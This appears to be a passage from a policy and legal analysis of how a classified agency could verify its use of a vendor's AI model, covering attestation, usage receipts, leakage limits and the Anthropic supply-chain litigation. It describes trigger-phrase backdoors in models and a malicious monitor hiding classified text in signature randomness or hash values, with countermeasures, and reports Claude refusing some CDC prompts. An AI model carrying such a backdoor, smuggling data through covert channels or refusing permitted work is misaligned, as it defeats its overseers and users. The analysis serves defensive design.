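Staff have to analyse how a change would affect security before they make it, and a significant change can send the system back to the authorizing official. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management Framework Entrance Criteria Guidance* (2025) describes how a component that has already passed an assessment can be added to an authorized system through the system's change-management process, with reassessment as necessary. The guidance gives the example of an NSA-certified radio.

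None of these rules mentions usage receipts or licence counters. The table below shows the likely treatment of changes to the agency's system, inferred from the general rules.

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| New revocation list or chip certificates | Routine import under an approved procedure |
| Monthly licence in an agreed format | The same |
| New version of the classifier | Security analysis and tests, perhaps a partial reassessment |
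| New model | The same, plus tests of its behaviour |
| First receipt sent outside the building | Separate approval of the transfer |
| Move to another classified network | New authorization decision |

In October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to approve vendors' software faster. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reports that the Army intends to use advanced AI models in the security testing. That could shorten the wait for a new classifier's approval, provided the developer lets the testers examine it.

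### Encrypted weights and sealed code

The agency would receive the developer's encrypted weights as a file of perhaps several hundred gigabytes that its scanners cannot read. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, while others, such as safetensors, hold only numbers and labels. If the approved loader accepted only formats that cannot contain code, the agency would have much less reason to fear malware, though a flaw in the loader could still be dangerous.

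A model could also have been trained to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. Encrypting the weights makes little difference to this danger, because engineers cannot find such behaviour by reading them. The agency has to test the running model, and it can do that without a readable copy of the weights. Without one, however, its specialists would lose some methods that examine the model's internal activity.

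Sealed code is a bigger problem. One optional control in the NIST catalogue prohibits machine code that comes without source code or from sources with little or no warranty, though the authorizing official can make an exception for a compelling mission need. Agencies already use plenty of commercial software without seeing its source code, so an official could approve a sealed monitor. But this monitor would read every classified prompt on behalf of a company that suspects its customer, so the official might reasonably hold it to a higher standard than other commercial software.

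Inspection cannot solve the problem of a server that cannot restart without a key from the outside developer. The NIST catalogue includes a control for keeping information available when users lose their keys, and an official might apply the same reasoning to this server.

The developer and the agency could at least keep separate keys. The developer's key would unlock the weights, and the agency's keys would protect the prompts, answers and stored log. An agency would be very unlikely to let an outside company hold a key to classified text.

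A signed update fits the existing rules fairly well, but a company can sign a harmful update. The agency would test the update on a separate machine and could add its own signature before the servers accepted it, so that neither side could change the software alone.

Going back to an old version is harder. The Department of War requires software designers to address rollback and recovery, because a new version may fail during an operation. But the developer's protections are partly meant to stop the agency from restoring an old log, reusing an old licence or starting a monitor with a known flaw. The software could let staff return to the previous approved version while the counter and log continued from their latest state. If that version had a serious flaw, the agency and the developer would have to choose between running it anyway and interrupting the service.

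### Approved cryptography

The Department of War also requires that any encryption of stored or transmitted data use algorithms the government has validated under a standard called FIPS. Fortanix's key module had a FIPS 140-2 certificate, but NIST scheduled certificates under that version to move to its historical list in September 2026. An agency that accepts the risk may keep such a module in an existing system, but a buyer would now normally look for FIPS 140-3 certification.

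National security systems also have to follow the NSA's list of approved algorithms, currently CNSA 2.0, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The NSA expects most new purchases to comply from January 1, 2027. For ordinary hashing, the list includes SHA-384 and SHA-512 but not SHA-256. A programmer can easily switch the usage log to an approved hash, but the signatures on attestation reports are harder to change because the chip's built-in keys and firmware determine them. Current server chips and GPUs generally use older elliptic-curve signatures, so an agency might need an exception or newer hardware.

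Zero-knowledge proofs have no comparable approved standard. This would matter less if a proof stayed in the building, where it is used only to check arithmetic. Once a proof leaves, only its mathematics would prevent the developer from learning about a classified prompt. The same is true of a salted hash, although its algorithm is approved. No public rule appears to settle whether the hash of a classified record is itself classified.

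### Attestation and the authorizing official

Anand Kashyap, the chief executive of Fortanix, argues for attestation in a commentary for Federal News Network. Officials usually judge a system from documents and periodic audits, and Kashyap calls a hardware-signed report a much stronger basis for authorization than a policy document. He also says that an air gap does not protect against an administrator who is already inside and can read prompts in a server's memory.

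Kashyap's company sells this technology, but the argument is sound for an official who trusts the chips. The official is better placed to use attestation than the developer, because a verifier inside the classified network can send a new nonce every few minutes. That closes most of the two-week gap that a courier leaves. Frequent checks would also fit the Pentagon's move toward continuous monitoring and ODNI's desire to replace implicit trust with continuous verification.

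A protected environment that hides prompts from a dishonest administrator also hides them from the agency's security tools. If the sealed monitor contained a backdoor, staff searching the server's memory for malware would see only encrypted data. The attestation report would still match, because the chip would have loaded exactly the program the developer supplied, including the backdoor.

Inspection and reproducible builds resolve much of this conflict, because government engineers could read the source code and the agency's assessor could confirm that the attested programs match it. The Department of War already considers release signatures and support for reproducible builds when judging third-party software. Only the model's weights would have to remain secret from the agency.

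The separate assessor under ICD 503 is well suited to review any secret classifier rules, because the assessor could examine them without passing them to the translation desk. If the classifier is a neural network, the assessor would have to rely on tests to evaluate it.

Reproducible builds also don't let government engineers verify the chip maker's firmware unless the maker publishes its source. The agency would still depend on the developer for keys and updates. With those exceptions, the official would be approving software that government engineers had read and built, which is a much easier decision than approving software they couldn't inspect.

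### Getting a receipt out of the building

Information leaving the system needs a different decision, about whether it is classified. To classify information under Executive Order 13526 (2009), an official with classification authority must find that its disclosure could damage national security and be able to describe the damage. These officials write classification guides, which other staff apply. A guide could set the classification of each usage receipt format in advance, for example by making a monthly yes-or-no answer unclassified and a daily count Secret, so that staff would not have to debate each receipt.

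The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. An agency therefore could not lawfully classify a receipt merely because it revealed misconduct or was embarrassing. It might still have a genuine security reason to do so, since a receipt showing improper surveillance could expose a related lawful operation. Unclassified information can also be subject to release limits, so the developer might not be allowed to receive even an unclassified receipt.

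To speed up such decisions, the Pentagon announced a pilot in October 2026 that will use AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information. According to a memo described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), outdated procedures have caused "dysfunction". A faster review might clear a receipt for release within hours, but software that examined each receipt separately could miss what a year of receipts revealed together.

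Receipts can also be classified. The developer could receive them at an approved facility if it had employees with the right clearances and a contract that allowed it. Those employees could examine detailed counts and tell their executives only whether the company should object, which would avoid much of the release problem.

A receipt can leave the classified side by several routes. One is a cross-domain device, which checks each field of a message and passes only what its rules allow. For the March receipt, it might require a date, a single digit for "yes" or "no", and a signature of fixed length, and it would reject free text. The device can enforce that format very reliably, but it cannot detect a false "yes" or information hidden in a string of random-looking characters.

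A one-way link, or data diode, has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. An outward link lets receipts leave without giving an outside attacker a path in. It does not inspect the data, so the agency would still need a filter or a human reviewer to check what leaves. An inward link could deliver licences and revocation lists, but it could not carry a signed acknowledgment back.

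The simplest way to move the receipt out is on a disc, with one employee copying the file, another checking it, and a courier carrying the disc. This would need an approved procedure and designated staff, because the military tightened its limits on copying files from its Secret network to removable media after the WikiLeaks disclosures of 2010. Monthly transfers seem manageable, but daily ones would be tedious and would give staff 30 chances a month to include the wrong file.

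### Harmless items that become secret together

Under classification by compilation, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something that none reveals alone and that meets the usual standard for secrecy. Suppose the agency sends the developer a daily count of translation requests. A single count of 28,250 reveals very little, but a month of counts shows what is normal, which makes a sharp rise noticeable.

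The developer may also know things the agency's reviewer does not. If it supplies three agencies, it could notice that usage rose at all three on the same evening, and a public report of a raid two days later might explain why. Even if each agency's count is harmless on its own, comparing them could reveal a joint operation and roughly when planning began.

So approval of the first count does not establish that the thirtieth is safe to release. The reviewer has to consider the whole series, other receipts sent to the same company, and information already public. This favours deciding on a complete reporting scheme at the start, with a yearly limit on how much it can release.

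### How much a receipt could carry

One way to set that limit is to count bits. A bit distinguishes between two possibilities, and each additional bit doubles that number. A message that can take *N* different values can carry at most log₂ *N* bits.

A daily count below about one million has almost 2²⁰ possible values, so it can carry up to 20 bits. Thirty such counts can carry up to 600 bits. A monthly yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, or 12 over a year. If the agency sometimes fails to send the answer, the developer can receive "yes", "no" or nothing, and the limit rises to about 1.6 bits a month.

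These are upper limits. Real counts usually carry less information because they are similar from day to day. The number of bits also doesn't measure potential damage, since one bit revealing whether the agency is reading a particular general's mail could do more harm than 600 bits about staff holidays. The calculation is most useful for comparing formats and for limiting how much information a malicious program could smuggle out.

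Suppose the agency's 941,000 March requests include 50,000 a day from March 17 to 19, when analysts are preparing a raid, and an average of 28,250 a day on the other 28 days. Daily reports would show the surge immediately. Even an exact monthly total might look unusual to a developer that had received several earlier ones, because without the surge it would have been about 876,000.

Rounding to the nearest 100,000 would hide this surge, because both 876,000 and 941,000 become 900,000. With a quota of one million, the reported figure could take only 11 values and would carry at most 3.5 bits of information. But if an ordinary month had produced 940,000 requests, the same surge would have pushed the reported figure from 900,000 to 1,000,000. The inspector general would also need the exact total to find 1,000 missing log entries.

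Delaying a release helps when the secret is short-lived. A count released six months after a raid cannot warn the target, though it may still reveal how the agency works or which crisis interested it. The delay also means a breach could continue for six more months before the developer learned of it.

The size and timing of a message can reveal as much as its contents. If the agency sent a longer file whenever a classifier raised more flags, an outsider could learn something from the file's length even if it were encrypted. The agency could avoid this by sending the same number of bytes at noon on the first working day of every month, whether or not anything had happened.

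### Hidden messages in signatures

A signed "yes" contains more than one bit because the signature has its own bits. Under the NSA's new list, a standard signature takes 4,627 bytes. Many signature methods use random numbers, so the same message can have a huge number of valid signatures. A malicious monitor could encode a few words from a classified prompt in its choice of signature and send them to the developer, while a reviewer would see only a correct answer and a valid signature.

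The United States met this problem in arms control in 1978, when it was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, realized that the signatures on the system's messages could contain a hidden channel. Ten bits would be enough to identify one of the 1,000 silos, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

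The agency could guard against this by inspecting and building the signing program itself. The program could use a version of the signing method that needs no random numbers, and a second, independently built copy could sign the same message with the same key. If the two signatures differed, staff would withhold the receipt.

The log's root hash needs a similar check. Its 384 bits look random, so a malicious program could replace them with encrypted text. The agency could recompute the root from the log with its own software and compare the two. The agency should also generate the random values in the log entries, because a program that chose them could try different values until part of the root encoded a message.

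### Which evidence would be easiest to release

Nobody has published a US agency decision on any of these items, so the following order, from easiest to hardest, is inferred from the rules and what each item reveals.

| Item | Most the content could carry, excluding the signature | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly yes-or-no | 1 bit | A "no" may point to a sensitive incident |
| Signed log head, with a fixed number of entries | 384 bits | A reviewer cannot read the hash |
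| Daily count | 20 bits a day, or 600 in 30 days | Surges can reveal operations |
| Sampled log entry | About 16,000 bits for a page of text | The entry contains classified content |

The monthly answer comes first because a reviewer can understand everything in it except the signature, which the reviewer can check separately. "Yes" would mean the agency's monitor had found no breach. An official might find even this too revealing if the ban were very specific. For instance, a monthly answer about one foreign city would reveal to the developer whether the agency was working there.

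The log head could theoretically carry more bits than a daily count, but if it is computed honestly and the agency pads the log with decoys, the developer can learn almost nothing about the requests from it. Without decoys, a daily head would reveal the same surge as a daily count. With padding to a fixed 60,000 entries a day, March 16 and March 17 would look the same. Some agencies might rank the head first because it reveals nothing about compliance. Others might refuse to export any value computed from classified text.

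A delay would weaken the head more than it would weaken a count, because the agency would have longer to erase recent entries undetected. Sending the head daily would keep that period short. A secure one-way link with an approved filter might make daily transfers practical, while a courier might limit the agency to weekly or monthly ones.

The sampled entry is by far the hardest to clear for release. If it came from the supply officer's messages, a reviewer would have to consider the words, the source, the analyst's interest in the officer and anything the developer could infer from the date. Blacking out all of that might leave nothing useful. Instead, the inspector general could read the original inside the building, check it against the log head and release only her answer.

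## Procurement law and the objection to vendor control

Security staff might clear a monthly "yes" for release, but the developer would first have to get the reporting requirement into its contract. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop two contract terms, neither of which required such reporting. Two federal courts, each applying a different supply-chain statute, then reached opposite conclusions about whether the exclusion was lawful. Their reasoning suggests what could happen to a developer that insists on usage reports or expiring licences.

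### From a contract term to a supply-chain risk

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the customer use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's policy forbids it. Anthropic had faced a similar demand since the fall of 2025, during talks about offering Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it wanted to.

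Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael was still trading contract drafts with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

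The designation relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The statutes define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
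| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a national security system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" a product or the information on it |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

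In the California case, Judge Rita Lin read § 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She wrote that a vendor does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. That reasoning would also protect a developer that openly asked for evidence of how a customer used its model. The district court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and not properly considered less intrusive measures. The Pentagon could have removed Claude through its normal purchasing powers.

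Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under § 4713. In April, that court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. In September, it upheld the exclusion two to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition but held that those conclusions did not control the broader one.

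### How the majority read "manipulate" and "deny"

Anthropic argued that Congress wrote § 4713 to stop hostile states and other bad actors, so the law should cover only those with ill intent. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. According to CCIA, he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning requires a bad motive or secrecy. The majority said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

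The conduct in question was training Claude to decline certain tasks. The D.C. Circuit said that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In a 2025 example from the California record, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The majority also relied on the Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's part in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The majority said the episode left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. According to Lin's ruling, however, Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude, which makes the episode look less alarming.

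Anthropic stated that it had no "kill switch", but the majority reasoned that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Attestation would not resolve this concern, because it can identify the version a server is running but not what Anthropic will train into the next one.

Under § 4713, an agency head who excludes a supplier must find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without first examining every contractor's use of Claude. So a developer that offered monitoring as an alternative to exclusion could not count on this court to make the Pentagon try it.

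The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The majority saw no retaliation, because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when negotiations over the clause failed. The judges wrote, "The nub of this dispute was contractual" (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). On that view, the First Amendment would protect a developer that campaigned for verification, but probably not one that refused to sign a contract without it.

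### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone. The statute lists "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded from this list and the law's history that "manipulate" covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She did not think Congress meant the word to cover a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

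She also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The statutory text gives both sides some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But nearly every software company skilfully arranges its product and declines to allow some uses of it, so the majority's definitions could cover most of the industry. Kevin Frazier's Lawfare article *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower purpose.

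On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour. The court appears not to have decided by early December. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the majority's reading will also govern the next § 4713 challenge.

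### Four designs under the broader definition

The case did not concern attestation, usage logs or expiring licences, so how § 4713 applies to them must be inferred. The definition has two parts, and a mechanism must fit at least one verb from each. First, someone must be able to do something to a product, such as extract data or manipulate its design. Second, the effect must be to surveil, deny, disrupt or manipulate the product's use or the information on it.

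| Design | Could it "extract data"? | Could it "deny" operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Log that only the customer holds | No | Only if the model stops when logging fails |
| Exported yes-or-no report | Arguably | No |
| Exported count | Yes, on a literal reading | No |
| Licence that can lapse | Not by itself | Yes |

A log that stays with the customer carries the least legal risk. Claude Gov already records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and Michael did not object to them in the memorandum justifying the designation, as far as the district court describes it. The main danger is software that blocks the model from running when it cannot write a log entry. A full disk could then stop the agency's translation work, which the majority might call denial. The developer could avoid this by letting the agency decide what happens when logging fails.

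An exported yes-or-no report contains very little data, but the statute sets no minimum. The report also gives the developer information about the product's "use", which the law protects against surveillance. The developer's best reply would be that it extracted nothing, because the agency's own staff produced, reviewed and sent the report. This reply would be weaker if the developer's software sent the report automatically.

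An official might also argue that the report's signature could carry hidden text from a classified prompt. A developer that did this would be extracting data by deception, which even Henderson's reading seems to cover. Letting the agency build and inspect the signing program would therefore protect the agency's secrets and give the developer some legal protection.

The same arguments apply to an exported count, but an official could more easily call it surveillance because daily totals can reveal when an operation is under way. The agency could round the count or stop the export, and either would be far less intrusive than banning the supplier. The developer would therefore have a better argument than Anthropic had, since an agency can turn off a report but cannot easily remove behaviour trained into a model. The argument might still fail, because the majority accepted a "clean break".

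A licence that can lapse closely fits the majority's definitions, because the developer sets the software not to run after a certain date. It would still fit them even if the developer were open about this and had a good motive. The same is true of encrypted weights if the agency's servers need a new key from the developer each time they restart. A licence that reported overuse without blocking it would avoid most of this problem.

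A reporting system could still lead to a kind of denial, because the developer might refuse to supply the next model if the March report showed a breach. The majority thought the Pentagon needs new versions, but a company that merely stops selling has not manipulated a product the Pentagon already has. Applying the statute to that refusal would therefore stretch it further than applying it to a lapsing licence would.

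By contrast, on Lin's reading of § 3252, none of the four designs would qualify if the developer disclosed it and used it only as agreed.

The customer's agreement would help a developer under § 4713 but would not guarantee protection. The Pentagon used Claude for about a year under a policy containing the two bans, and awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million during that time. It then called the company a risk. A later defense secretary could similarly object to a log that an earlier one had accepted.

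The developer may also lose business with other companies, not just the sale to the agency, because Section 4713 lets an agency bar subcontracts that use the supplier. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The government had described the § 3252 designation more narrowly. Its lawyers gave an assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

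A developer would probably be safer asking for verification before the Pentagon or its contractors adopted its model. The majority upheld the exclusion because of the risk from Claude's "continued integration" into military systems. If a model were not yet in those systems, the Pentagon would have less reason to do more than choose another supplier.

### Safeguards the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI

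The Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI on February 27, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's supply-chain designation. OpenAI's published terms permit "all lawful purposes", which satisfies the January directive. But OpenAI keeps control of the safety stack and says it will not supply a model without guardrails. It also says the contract holds the Pentagon to current surveillance and weapons laws, even if Congress or the department later loosens them. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to other developers, and told the government that Anthropic should not receive the designation.

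The Pentagon therefore seems willing to accept some safeguards run by a vendor, although the evidence is OpenAI's own account and the government has redacted the contract's section on oversight. The wording of the limits may have mattered, because OpenAI's contract mostly refers to existing law and policy. A classifier that looked for illegal surveillance would therefore enforce rules the Pentagon already accepts, whereas Anthropic wanted bans that did not depend on what the law allowed. Another developer might have more success if it offered to verify that use was lawful, though it would probably have to accept the Pentagon's interpretation of the law.

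OpenAI's safeguards also fit the majority's definitions. A company with full discretion over its safety stack can "arrange, operate, or control" how the system behaves, and it declines to allow a request when its classifier blocks one. The Pentagon has not called OpenAI a supply-chain risk, and § 4713 does not require it to. But if relations worsened, OpenAI could not safely assume that its safeguards fell outside the statute, even though it had disclosed them and the Pentagon had accepted them. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would be in this position.

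The contracts released so far do not show whether the Pentagon accepted similar safeguards from Google or xAI. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He would presumably reject a licence that let a vendor stop a model, but he might not object to a log kept on site.

### Elected government and private suppliers

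The Pentagon's broader argument is that the military should be directed by officials whom voters choose, rather than by an unelected software company. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more carefully that a vendor able to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage.

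Michael said, for example, that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. If so, a commander in an emergency might have had to wait for a company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei has said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But if a policy allows exceptions, someone must decide when to grant them, and a company cannot judge a military emergency as well as the people handling it.

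The argument also applies to verification, because information can give a supplier influence. A developer that received daily counts could question an operation or use a suspicious total to press for new terms. The Pentagon objected when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use, so it would probably be wary of a system designed to prompt such questions every month.

One answer is that the government can decline to buy. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made this point to the D.C. Circuit, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If elected officials read a licence and accept its terms, they have exercised control over the purchase. This argument is strongest before the military depends on a product. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that replacing a model can take months.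 During that time, a supplier that could stop the model would have considerable power over its customer.

Disclosed verification also differs from sabotage, which has to be hidden because the customer would remove it. With a usage log, government engineers can read the code, test it, decide what data leaves the building and refuse an update. If the software does only what both sides agreed, it gives the developer no new way to alter an operation. A licence that lapses can be disclosed just as openly, but it still lets the developer stop the model. The democratic-control argument is therefore strong against that kind of licence and much weaker against a log for the agency's inspector general.

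Congress is also part of the elected government, and it already requires audits of some surveillance searches. It could require agencies to keep tamper-evident logs of their AI use and let inspectors general read them. The requirement would come from elected lawmakers, so a developer would not have to risk its federal business by demanding it. Congress would still have to decide whether the developer should receive any of the results.
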